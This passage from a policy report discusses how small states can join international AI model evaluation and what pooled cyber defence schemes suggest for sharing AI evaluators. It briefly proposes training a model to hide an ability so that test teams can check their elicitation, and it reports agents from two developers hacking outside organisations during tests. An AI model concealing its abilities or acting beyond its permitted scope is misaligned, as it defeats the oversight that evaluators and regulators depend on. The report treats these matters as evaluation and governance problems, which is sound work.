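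Kenya's contribution is closer to what a small unit could manage. The same four Kenyans seem to have worked on both exercises. In the first, they marked Kiswahili answers and wrote the section on that language. In the second, they also wrote ten new fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and studied transcripts from the cybersecurity tests. France and Kenya were the only non-lead countries to contribute new tasks and tools. Kenya was credited as a co-author, gained practice in designing tests for agents, and got frauds that matter at home included in the test.

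Adan and colleagues think this amounts to less than it seems. They distinguish between setting the rules of a test, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, and contributing material under somebody else's rules. They also ask who controls the computers and access to the models. Kenya contributed more material in its second exercise, but Singapore still ran Kenya's tasks and scored them by its own method. Adan and colleagues classify both of Kenya's roles as "extractive collaboration", their term for work where outsiders hold the resources and most or all of the control over design.

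The label is probably too harsh for the language exercise. The prompts are public and both models were open-weight, so Kenya could have repeated the test without anyone's permission if it had the staff and a modest amount of computing. Canada, a much richer country, was in the same position, with no record of running models in any exercise. Adan and colleagues worked from published documents and acknowledge that both countries may have chosen their roles. Their criticism is stronger for the agent exercise, because one of the two agents was a closed model and there is no record of Kenya having a right to keep using the set-up.

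### Is language work a way in or a dead end?

A small state can offer its language more easily than anything else, because no large institute can replace native speakers. The people who mark answers have also changed the evaluation method. Markers in the second exercise saw the AI judge's verdicts beside the answers and complained that this could sway them, so Singapore separated the verdicts from the answers in the third. Discussion among the markers also led to a new category for answers that nobody could sensibly call safe or unsafe.

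But this influence depends on whether the leader is willing to listen. AI judges were least reliable in some of the languages whose speakers had the least control over the judging. A Kiswahili speaker could see that an AI judge was wrong but could not replace it. Members can also include a language without its home country taking part. The third exercise included Telugu and Hindi, although no Indian institute belongs to the Network.

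A further problem for smaller languages is that other members could easily leave them out of tests when time is short. Tens of millions of people speak Kiswahili, so developers and other governments have reasons to care how models behave in it. Estonian has only about a million speakers, though other members might welcome it as a hard case for testing safeguards.

Japan and France had more say because they contributed more than fluency in a language. A Japanese institute had written 48 of the prompts in the second exercise, and Japan ran tests of its own. France supplied a cybersecurity benchmark for that exercise and a set of agent tasks for the next. A small state could do something similar by writing 50 good questions about a problem it knows well, such as fraud against users of a national digital identity system, and offering them with a marking guide. Other countries could use the questions,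 so the state's role in later exercises would depend less on whether its language was included.

A small state should also negotiate its role before agreeing to translate anything. Adan and colleagues suggest that each participant lead at least one group of tasks, including its scoring, and get direct access to the models. They also suggest that participants be free to publish separately and keep the tools and data they helped to build. A team of two could not do all of this, but it could run the tests in its own language independently, which would show whether it can repeat them after the exercise ends.

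States can easily underestimate the work involved. For each language in the third exercise, participants had to translate 156 tasks and 132 tools, then mark 312 records of agents' behaviour. If each translation takes 15 minutes and each record takes ten, that is 124 hours, or about three weeks for one person. Meetings, disputed marks and the written analysis could easily double that time. Australia drew on researchers from five organisations, including part of its national science agency and a university institute (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)). A smaller country could pay university linguists to translate and have its evaluators do the marking.

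### Routes for a state outside the Network

The time in this table is a rough estimate for a country that takes the work seriously.

| Route | Staff time a year | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the Network and attend its open events | 1 week | Almost none |
| Joint test with one member institute | 6 to 8 weeks | The questions and marking in one's own language, and some of the method |
| Adviser to the International AI Safety Report | 2 to 3 weeks | Comments on drafts |
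| Scientist on the UN panel | 6 to 10 weeks, mostly the scientist's own | None for the government, which cannot instruct the scientist |
| UN Global Dialogue | 2 weeks, mostly diplomats' | Political priorities, but not tests |
| Commenting and voting on standards | 3 weeks | One vote, the same as a large country |
| Leading a new standard | 15 weeks or more, for about three years | The wording of a method that others will use |

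The two-person unit in the earlier example has seven spare weeks, and one joint test would use all of them. It could instead follow the standards work and advise on the safety report, but it would get no practice in testing.

Neither the announcement of the Network's new name nor UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting mentions observers or partner countries. But industry and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting, so a visiting evaluator from a small state might be welcome too. An EU member has a better option because it can press the AI Office to include its language in the next exercise.

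A small team usually makes the best use of its time by working jointly with a single institute. The two can choose a question that matters to both, and the smaller partner is harder to overlook than it would be in a group of ten. Singapore would be an obvious partner for tests in several languages. The small state risks depending on one institute's methods and goodwill, so it should keep its own copy of the tests and results.

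Regional groups may make such work easier to arrange. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). That gives Iceland and the Baltic states a reason to propose a joint test now, before the programme fills up. In South-East Asia, Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* points to the ASEAN AI Safety Network as a way for countries to pool resources. This could help ASEAN members such as Brunei and Timor-Leste, which are far too small to run an institute like Singapore's.

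The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises published research for governments. About 30 countries nominated advisers for the first edition in 2025, including Ireland, New Zealand and Singapore. An adviser reads drafts early and meets specialists from elsewhere, which is well worth a few weeks' work. However, the report involves no model testing, and one adviser's comments will seldom change its conclusions.

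The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. A small country is lucky to have one, and because members serve in a personal capacity, it cannot use that person as its representative. Every government can speak at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in 2026. In *Closing remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations*, Singapore's digital minister argued that the UN's value lies in its "legitimacy and inclusiveness". She added that governments broadly agree on principles such as fairness and safety, and that the challenge is putting them into practice. The Dialogue can help with the principles, but governments won't learn how to run tests there.

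Standards bodies are slower and duller, but probably underrated. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave (Semilla, 2026, *Singapore proposes new global standard for AI benchmarking, red teaming*). By then Singapore had spent more than a year leading tests of this kind with other governments, so it could propose methods it had already tried. A state of 1.3 million people could not easily lead such a project. But national standards bodies each have one vote, and a single well-informed comment could end up in a text that suppliers everywhere follow. For example, a small state could suggest that any test using an AI judge must check that judge in every language the test covers. Large companies also know that comments can shape standards, and they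 send far more people to the meetings.

### The call for a global body

In autumn 2026 several smaller countries began to press for stronger measures. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders of 20 countries, including Iceland, Estonia and Latvia, backed it at the start, and by the next day it had the support of 21 countries' leaders and the European Commission.

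The signatories want mandatory testing before release, with outside experts who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, check compliance and bring states together when AI passes agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed.

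Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed, and on 12 October he went further by calling for an independent global body that could audit AI systems and tighten its requirements over time (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). Such a body could give every government the results of tests that only a few can run, so a small state would no longer depend on an ally's goodwill to see them.

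Wong next made a more modest proposal at an online meeting of leaders that Norway and Finland hosted on 28 October. He suggested a voluntary pilot in which countries would report AI failures and near misses to one another, starting with common categories and a secure way to report. The hosts promised talks among experts but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). A small state could join a pilot like this with one part-time official and would learn about failures abroad that developers might not publicise.

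Two meetings in November moved the idea along, but neither created an inspectorate with access to models. In Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and leading AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*). On 23 November the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, a country of fewer than 300,000 people. According to the Finnish transport and communications ministry, the summit's main message was that AI should be human-centric and well governed and that countries should share its benefits more evenly (Telecompaper, *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*).

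The main obstacle is that most frontier developers are in the United States and China, the two countries least likely to accept outside audits. Without their support, a global body could still test open-weight models and anything available through a paid account. It could not require access to closed models before release, which is the access a small state is least able to get on its own.

### A small club or everyone?

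The argument for a selective technical group is mostly practical. Joint testing needs people who can run tests, and it sometimes involves secrets such as unpatched software flaws. Participants also have to agree on details such as what counts as unsafe behavior. In the third exercise, nine institutes found it hard to decide whether an agent had acted unsafely by sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Among 193 governments, the definition of harm could become a diplomatic dispute, especially for questions about politics or religion.

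The Network leaves out most countries. Even counting every EU country as a member, it covers 35 of the UN's 193 states. The other 158 use many of the same models, often in languages that the members do not test. They also have no say in methods that may become international standards.

The Network's own record also weakens the case for selective membership. If countries were members because they could run tests, all of them would presumably have run some. Canada and Kenya have no record of doing so, and the United States, which helped to lead the pilot, took no part in the third exercise. A small group can also be slow, and this one went more than a year without publishing a joint exercise.

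*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an opinion piece from the National University of Singapore, proposes a way between the two. It calls for an international AI agency that would support common testing standards, collect evidence and help governments build their own capacity, without licensing every model. The agency could also house the Network permanently. A coalition of willing states would start it, because "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis". This is sensible, but such a coalition can turn into another closed club. Whether it stays open depends on the rules for joining, which the founders would have to settle before they got used to working only with one another.

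A simpler reform, requiring no new agency, would be to admit countries to individual Network exercises if they bring a language or set of tasks that the others lack and at least one person who can run the test. A state of one million could meet that condition with the team of two described earlier. The permanent members could keep sensitive findings to themselves. The Network's planned work on agents would be a good place to try this reform.

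## What shared cyber defence shows about pooling

Pooling means that several states share staff, tools, money or findings under agreed rules. A joint test is a brief form of it, and cyber defence has longer-lasting ones. Like AI evaluation, cyber defence is short of specialists, and small states have shared theirs since 2008, so its record is the closest precedent for pooling AI evaluators.

### Estonia in 2007

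In April 2007, the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed, and attackers flooded Estonian websites with so much traffic that ordinary users could not reach them. The attacks lasted about three weeks and hit ministries, newspapers and banks in a country of 1.3 million people, most of whom already banked online. The largest bank had to close its online service for a time. Russia denied responsibility, and nobody has proved who directed the attacks.

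When the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia began, the country's national computer emergency team was about a year old and had only a handful of staff. It called people it knew for help, including engineers at Estonian banks and telecoms companies and similar teams abroad. It also needed foreign network operators to block the attack traffic near its source, which operators are reluctant to do for strangers. Several engineers whom the operators trusted happened to be in Tallinn for a conference, and they vouched for the Estonians. The attacks did little lasting damage, but this was partly luck and the help was almost entirely informal, so the case is better evidence for the value of trusted contacts than for that of any institution.

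Estonia had proposed a cyber defence centre to NATO in 2004, and the alliance had approved the concept in 2006. CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision*, the centre's own history, calls the 2007 attacks a "wake-up call" to other nations. Seven states opened the centre in Tallinn in May 2008. Estonia could move that quickly after the attacks because it had already spent three years preparing the proposal.

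Small states now use several arrangements, which differ mainly in who supplies the experts and who may call on them.

| Arrangement | Members | People | Money | Who may ask for help | How fast it comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), Tallinn | 39 nations | Staff from member nations | Member nations pay | Members and NATO, for training and research | It is not an emergency service |
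| Cyber Defence League, Estonia | Volunteers in one country | Probably a few hundred | Estonia's defence budget; volunteers work unpaid | Estonian authorities | No set time, but the volunteers live there |
| EU Cyber Rapid Response Teams | 12 EU states | 20–22 experts | Members lend their own experts and tools | Members, other EU states, EU bodies and missions, partner countries | No stated time; election missions have a date fixed in advance |
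| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | The EU, with Moldova and Ukraine | Private companies | €36 million for 2025–2027 | National cyber authorities and EU institutions | Not public |
| Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network (PaCSON) | Pacific island governments, Australia and New Zealand | Officials who already have national jobs | Mostly Australia | Members, for information and advice | It has no response team |

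### Training together in Tallinn

CCDCOE does research, teaches and runs exercises. Its founders were Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Germany, Italy and Spain. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO-Accredited Centres of Excellence 2026 Catalogue* (2026) explains that NATO does not pay the centre's running costs and cannot give it orders. NATO can submit requests, and a steering committee of the countries that pay for the centre decides which to support. Each NATO member that sponsors the centre has one vote, so Latvia's vote counts as much as Germany's. States outside NATO, such as Ukraine, can join the centre and take part in the committee's discussions but do not vote.

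In 2025 the centre taught nearly 600 people in 24 courses held in Tallinn and elsewhere, and about 8,000 in 16 online courses. The classroom courses offered about 15 places per member. That is few for Germany, but it could cover every cyber specialist in a small ministry, which could never develop so many courses alone. NATO Allied Command Transformation does not report whether the training made the students' networks safer.

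The centre is best known for Locked Shields, an annual exercise in which teams defend computer systems against live attacks. Four nations took part in the first one in 2010, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports that 41 nations and more than 4,000 people took part in April 2026. They formed 16 teams, each playing a rapid reaction force sent to help an invented ally called Berylia. Over two days the teams defended Berylia's power grid, 5G network and election system against about 8,000 attacks, while also handling legal questions and public statements. The teams work from their own countries, so a state with little money for travel can still take part.

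A joint team from Latvia and Singapore came first in the multinational cyber defence exercise Locked Shields, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). Latvia has fewer than two million people. Singapore's cyber command and the cyber unit of Latvia's National Guard jointly led the team, according to the Singapore Ministry of Defence's *Digital and Intelligence Service Concludes Participation in Multinational Exercise Locked Shields 2026* (2026). For the first time, Singapore added staff from its energy regulator and from IMDA, the agency that sets its AI policy.

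Singapore had also been on one of the three highest-scoring teams in 2025, that time with Germany, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). Good results with two partners suggest that Singapore's specialists are strong. The ranking is weaker evidence about Latvia's specialists, because a joint score does not separate the two countries' work.

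The exercise is still valuable to a country that struggles to judge its own experts, a problem Randma-Liiv found in small administrations. The organisers know every attack they launched and can tell a team which ones it missed, which few managers in a country with five cyber specialists could do. But the exercise measures how well a team defends a simulated network over two days, so a country could do well every year and still leave old flaws in its real hospital systems.

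### Volunteers

Estonia also draws on people with other jobs. IT specialists from companies, universities and public bodies train in their free time with the Cyber Defence Unit of the Estonian Defence League, a voluntary military organisation. The unit, often known as the Cyber Defence League, grew out of the informal cooperation of 2007. Its exact size is not public, but outside estimates put it in the low hundreds, which is more specialists than the government could afford to employ.

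The best recent evidence of the volunteers' skill is from March 2026, when a joint team of the unit and the University of Tartu won the Partners' Run, a 16-team rehearsal for Locked Shields, for the second year in a row (University of Tartu, 2026). The volunteers can evidently work well with academics under pressure. It is harder to know how many would be free in a real emergency, because an attack on the whole country would also hit the banks and telecoms companies that employ them.

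### Teams that travel

The EU Cyber Rapid Response Teams go to the country that needs help. Lithuania coordinates them under PESCO, a framework in which groups of EU states develop defence capabilities together. PESCO's *Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security (CRRT)* (2025) lists 12 participating states, including Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia, each with fewer than three million people. The 12 states together set aside 20 to 22 experts for 12 months at a time, so a member lends fewer than two people on average and can call on about twenty. Members take turns leading, so no country has to run the team permanently. Croatia led the fifth rotation, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence.

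The team took years to become useful. The project began in March 2018, and the team declared itself fully operational in 2021 after an exercise. The first mission PESCO lists for it was to Moldova in November 2022. In 2025 the experts were still using individual members' toolkits while a consortium developed a common one. AI evaluators could probably avoid the wait for common tools, since Inspect and Moonshot are free and already work in many countries.

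Ukraine was the first to ask for help in a real crisis. The European Defence Agency's *Activation of first capability developed under PESCO points to strength of cooperation* (2022) announced the activation in the week of Russia's full-scale invasion. At the time, a team typically had 8 to 12 experts from six states. PESCO's later list of deployments omits Ukraine, which suggests that the invasion prevented the mission from doing much.

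Three of the six missions reported since then were planned around an election. The other three were two checks for weaknesses in Moldova's systems and support for an EU training mission in Mozambique, according to PESCO. Teams helped Lithuania during the European Parliament election in June 2024 and Moldova during its presidential election and EU referendum that October. In Moldova, experts from eight states learned how the government's systems worked. They then looked for weaknesses, partly by trying to break in, and watched for attacks during the vote, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. The largest mission so far ended on 10 June 2026 in Armenia, where eight states again sent experts to work on government networks and monitor an election. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *EU Cyber Rapid Response Team concludes deployment* (2026) describes their work but gives no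 results, such as how many weaknesses they found or how many Armenia fixed.

A short visit can also have little lasting effect. A year after the Moldovan mission, Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, said it had mostly been a deployment for election day and that he wanted the cooperation to become long-term (LRT, 2025).

Moldova's next election, the parliamentary vote in 2025, provides rare evidence about outcomes. Before the vote, attackers took over thousands of home internet routers, and on election day they tried to overwhelm the systems that check voters and report results. They largely failed. WatchDog.MD's *Cyber Operations and Hybrid Election Interference in Moldova's 2025 Elections* (2026), by a Moldovan civil society group, credits the authorities and their partners but does not mention the Rapid Response Teams. The attacks may have failed because the teams had found weaknesses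 in 2024, or because of the work of Moldova's own staff. Paper ballots and hand counting also meant that the attackers could not change the result directly.

### Paying companies to stand by

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve relies on private companies instead of officials. Under the European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025), the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, hires the companies and assesses requests for help. National cyber crisis authorities and incident response teams can apply. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* puts the funding at €36 million for a programme running from 2025 to 2027. An equal share for each of the 27 EU members would be about €440,000 a year. At an assumed €1,500 a day, that would buy roughly 300 days of an expert's time, which could make a real difference to Malta but very little to France.

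Two of the rules ENISA follows would suit AI evaluation. If no member needs the hours ENISA has booked, ENISA can use them for preparation, so the money is not wasted in a quiet year. ENISA also has each company's ownership checked before admitting it. An AI pool would need a similar check on whether testers earn money from the developers whose models they test.

Countries outside the EU can apply for the Reserve's help only if they have joined the EU's Digital Europe funding programme on terms that allow it. Moldova was the first to gain access. Ukraine followed on 15 June 2026, when the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026) announced the decision. Ukraine can ask for help when an attack is too large for its own teams, and the Reserve's experts can trace what happened and restore systems, according to The Record's *EU grants Ukraine access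 to cybersecurity reserve for major attacks*. Natalia Tkachuk, a senior Ukrainian security official, told the outlet that Ukraine also gives its partners intelligence on Russian hacking methods and hopes its own companies will join the Reserve. A state that contributes to a shared scheme is less likely to become a permanent recipient of aid.

Outsiders can say little about how well the Reserve works. *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine* reports that Moldova had benefited from it before Ukraine joined, but that ENISA told Agence Europe it could not reveal which services it had provided or to whom. The Cyber Europe exercise first tested the procedure for calling on the Reserve in 2026, in a scenario with paralysed ports and stranded trains, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). Secrecy about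 victims is reasonable, since attackers could exploit the details. But ENISA could, without naming anyone, publish how long companies take to arrive, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to rely on the Reserve.

### The Pacific and Costa Rica

Very small states often have no experts to lend. Since 2018, PaCSON has connected the officials responsible for cyber incidents in most Pacific island countries with their counterparts in Australia and New Zealand. Australia has paid for most of it. Members share warnings, tools and advice, and they meet often enough to know whom to call. A network like this costs little and is probably the right place to start for a country with one or two specialists, but the country still needs people who can rebuild a server after an attack.

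In November 2022, a cyberattack knocked out government email and websites for about a month in Vanuatu, a PaCSON member with a little over 300,000 people. Officials went back to paper and used private email accounts. Australia sent specialists to help with the repairs. The two countries already had contact through the network, which may have made the request easier, but PaCSON's other small members could not send a team. In the terms of shelter theory, the smallest states still needed a protector after pooling their contacts.

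Costa Rica, with about five million people, fared worse the same year. In April 2022 the criminal group Conti broke into the finance ministry and demanded $10 million, which the government refused to pay. Tax and customs systems were down for weeks, and traders had to file paper forms. On 8 May the new president, Rodrigo Chaves, took office and declared a national emergency. At the end of the month another group, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, and staff had to switch off the digital patient records.

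The United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft all offered help during the crisis. The largest sum came much later, in March 2023, when the United States announced $25 million to strengthen Costa Rica's cyber defences. Most of the help therefore arrived after most of the damage had been done. A standing agreement would have settled in advance whom to call, who would pay and which systems outside responders could enter, though it might not have kept Conti out. A prepared outside team could also have spent the six weeks between the first and second attacks checking the other public bodies.

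### Activity and results

The bodies that run these schemes mostly publish counts of people, courses and missions. For example, ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) says the agency improved the skills of more than 75,000 professionals through exercises, challenges and awareness campaigns, but that figure counts participants, whether or not they learned anything.

Some academic work has a similar problem. In his master's thesis, *Georgia’s, Moldova’s, and Ukraine’s cybersecurity engagements with the EU and NATO*, Schulz (2023) compared how the three countries work with the two organisations without belonging to either. He found exercises, training, information sharing and other support, and concluded that the three countries are sheltered politically, economically and socially. His findings are useful evidence that a state can get help without full membership. But he infers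 the protection from the amount of cooperation and does not test whether attacks did less damage because of it.

Shared cyber defence schemes could collect better evidence. After a visit, the host could record how many of the weaknesses it fixed within 90 days, and another team could check a sample a year later. A reserve could publish the median time between a request and the arrival of help. It is much harder to prove that a scheme prevented an attack, because serious attacks on any one small state are rare and nobody can observe how Moldova's election would have gone without the visiting experts.

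There is fairly solid evidence that pooling cyber specialists gives small states access to more training and expertise than they could pay for alone. It is plausible but unproven that this makes them safer. An official who proposes a shared AI unit should make that distinction when citing the cyber schemes, and not present them as proof that pooling works.

### What AI evaluators could copy

Shared training is the easiest part to copy. An online course on writing test questions, checking an AI grader or reading a system card would cost about the same for 20 students as for 2,000. Judging by CCDCOE's numbers, online teaching can reach many times more people than classrooms do, though new evaluators also need supervised practice.

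An exercise like Locked Shields could be even more useful for AI evaluation, where the hardest mistake to notice is failing to find an ability that a model has. The organisers could train an open-weight model to hide an ability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, unless the tester uses the right prompts or tools. Teams from ten countries would then have a week to report what the model can do. A team that declared it harmless would learn that its elicitation was too weak, which would help its minister judge how much to trust the team's next reassuring report. Every team could work from its own country, and the organisers could use a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability.

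AI evaluators also need contacts like those that helped Estonia in 2007. An evaluator who sees a strange result needs to know someone at a larger institute who will look at it that evening, and someone at the company who will believe the report. Such contacts are hard to make during a crisis. Regular exercises help create them, which may be the best reason for a small state to keep attending after it has learned the techniques.

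Standby experts also suit AI evaluation, especially work with a known date. Two evaluators from neighbouring countries could spend three weeks helping the example state test its benefits assistant before launch, much as the Rapid Response Teams arrive before an election. They could mark answers in English, examine the safeguards and challenge the local team's method, but would need the local team for the national language. Someone at home would have to learn the test well enough to repeat it after the next update, or the state would have the problem that Nausėda described.

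Volunteers are less well suited to AI evaluation. A bank's engineer who helps to defend Estonia shares roughly the government's interests, because an attack on the country threatens the bank too. But an AI specialist who works for a developer, or hopes to, has a reason to find its model safe. An AI version of the Cyber Defence League could still use its members for translation, marking and tests of other companies' products.

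### Permission

Moldova's cybersecurity service asked the Rapid Response Teams to come. They could then try to break into government systems because Moldova owned the networks and consented. An AI evaluator usually needs a company's consent as well, so states that pool their evaluators usually cannot authorise a test on their own.

Suppose five states share a team, and one of them has a contract that lets three named officials attack a model's safeguards. The other four states cannot simply borrow the account, because the company may treat an attack by anyone else on the team as misuse. A confidentiality clause may also stop the three officials from telling the rest of the team what they found. Cyber defenders have secrets too, but they can often share the technical details of an attack because the attacker is a common enemy.

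Pooling also offers little protection against losing access to models. The US directive of June 2026 covered all foreign nationals, so a team from eight European countries would have lost the two restricted models, just as a team from one country would have. Members can reduce this risk by using models from different developers, but this helps less if the developers are all American, because they are subject to the same government.

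These problems are smaller when the state has more control over the system being tested. Anyone can copy an open-weight model to a shared computer, so members of a pool can test it together without asking the developer. A ministry that buys a benefits assistant can require the supplier to let evaluators from partner states test it. The cyber analogy is therefore fairly good for domestic tests and work on open-weight models, but poor for tests of closed models before release.

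Success is also easier to see in cyber defence than in AI evaluation. If a website stays up during an attack, the defenders have done at least part of their job. But when a visiting AI team finds no problems, the model may be safe or the team may have lacked the skill to find them. Members of an AI pool would therefore need to check one another's work more than members of a cyber pool do, which would take up some of the time that pooling saves.

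### When everyone calls at once

A mutual-aid scheme works best when its members need help at different times. Suppose ten states share a team that can help two of them at once, and each state needs help in 5% of weeks. If the emergencies are unrelated, more than two states will need the team in about 1.2% of weeks. The members get almost full cover from a team a fifth of the size needed to help all ten at once.

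The calculation fails if one event hits all ten states at once. When a worm spreads worldwide or a new model makes it easier to attack software they all use, the team helps two states while the other eight wait. Sweden's municipalities had the same problem in the pandemic.

This problem is smaller for AI evaluation because part of the work needs doing only once. Suppose one person needs six weeks to study a new model's general abilities and another two weeks to check what it means for each country's services. Ten states working alone would need 80 weeks of work. A pool would need 26, with six for the common question and 20 for the national ones. But all ten states would still need their national work at the same time. Even if a team of five could divide the work perfectly, it would take more than five weeks, and the state it served last would wait more than a month for its results.

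This is a reason to pool the study of a model's general abilities and leave national checks to each member. Members also need a source of help outside the pool, ideally a large institute that has promised it in advance. Before an emergency, they should agree on the order in which the pool will serve them, because once one starts, every member will think it should come first.

### The argument from 2017

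*In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (Chatham House, 3 June 2026) makes a broader case for working together, starting from two crises in 2017. In the first, self-spreading malicious code disrupted English hospitals and more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide until a researcher found a way to switch it off. Weeks later, more malicious code caused turmoil in companies and governments. Chatham House concludes that countries in a crisis need technical authority, information they can trust, and private channels to other governments and to companies.

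It then describes two choices for middle powers. They can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or special treatment in return for access to AI, or they can coordinate with one another. Chatham House concedes that alignment has merit, because the next leap in cyber ability is unlikely to come from outside those two countries. But it warns that an aligned country may still lack the best models in a crisis. The US directive nine days later supported that warning, but it weakened the case for coordination just as much.

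Chatham House wants to strengthen the International Network so that members can share warnings and support rapid response teams across borders. Few small states belong to the Network, and the EU's shared cyber teams took more than four years to reach their first mission in Moldova. Adding two or three AI evaluators to the existing EU teams would probably be quicker than setting up new teams, at least for the 12 countries that take part.

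The second suggestion is to bargain with AI companies as a bloc, using their need for customers' trust and their interest in avoiding a widespread breakdown as leverage. This would work poorly for the smallest countries on their own. Ten states of 1.3 million people have 13 million between them, fewer than the Netherlands, so they would need larger partners to get much attention. The smallest countries can contribute more to the third suggestion, which is to set up private channels for an AI emergency. Chatham House names Singapore, Switzerland and Britain as possible hosts.

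The 2017 hospital attack also shows a limit of coordination between governments, though Chatham House does not draw this lesson. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw about two months earlier, but many of the victims had not installed it. Better coordination would have done little for a hospital where nobody acted on the warning. A pool of AI evaluators could tell ten small states on the same day that a new model makes old software easier to attack, but each state would still need someone who knows which of its hospitals run that software and has the authority to make them update it.

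## Designing a shared evaluation body

States that agree to pool their AI evaluators still have to settle who employs them, who pays and who sees the results. They can choose from four main designs. In a joint institute, the members fund one body with its own staff. In a lead-country arrangement, one member's institute tests for the whole group, and the others contribute money or people. In a division of labour, each member takes a specialty, such as cyberattacks or tests of agents, and shares its findings. In a common contract, the members jointly hire independent evaluators, much as the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve hires security companies.

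| Design | Cost | Speed | Bargaining power with developers | Secrecy | When a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint institute | High | Slow to set up, quick afterwards | Fair, if it can sign for every member | One set of rules and one secure system | The others pay more |
| Lead country | Low for everyone but the lead | Quick, if the lead already runs tests | Whatever the lead has | The lead sees everything and may pass on less | Little changes, unless the lead leaves |
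| Division of labour | Low | Slow when a question needs several specialties | Weak, because each member negotiates alone | Every member holds some of the secrets | The group loses a specialty |
| Common contract | Varies with use | Weeks, if the evaluators have reserved time | Depends on the evaluators' own access | Private evaluators hold the results | The others may lose a bulk discount |

The division of labour is fragile, though it looks cheap because nobody has to build anything new. Suppose each of six members has its own specialty and two people who can cover it. If each pair has a 4% chance of both leaving within a year, as in the earlier example, the chance that the group loses at least one specialty is about 22% (1 − 0.96⁶), even if no government withdraws. Members would also struggle to judge one another's work, since by design no two have the same skills.

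A joint institute builds lasting skills, but its members need to find a host, agree on rules and recruit people before it can test anything. A lead country avoids this delay if it already has enough skilled evaluators. However, it will put its own emergencies first, so the other members should get a written promise of a fixed number of weeks of its team's time each year. A common contract with outside evaluators is the easiest design to start and stop, but it leaves few skills at home, and the evaluators may also earn money from the developers whose models they test.

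A group with no obvious leader should probably begin with a two-year shared contract, managed by one or two officials. If the members can agree on what to buy and then use the results, they will have a much better case for an institute.

### The EU AI Office

The nearest thing to a joint institute that already works is the EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models for 27 countries. Its powers come from the EU's AI Act. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out three that can follow one another:

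- Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information from a developer.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can use this power when the documents are not enough or when its scientific panel warns of a serious risk.
- Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

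The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a developer's promises legally binding, which may be quicker than pursuing a case.

Developers have had to follow the rules since 2 August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes technical talks with developers as the preferred first step, with the formal powers in reserve. The Office used those powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

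A harder case followed in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. The incidents happened during the companies' own tests, and it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. States that set up a shared body can avoid this dispute by saying in their agreement whether it covers models that a developer is still testing.

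The Office is short of people for this work. In spring 2026 it had more than 140 staff, but only a little over 40 worked in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). By August, that unit and the one for regulation and compliance together had 71 people, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Hiring has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 the Office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. By August 2026 it had found an adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. Six small states would recruit from the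 same pool with less money and less name recognition.

### The scientific panel

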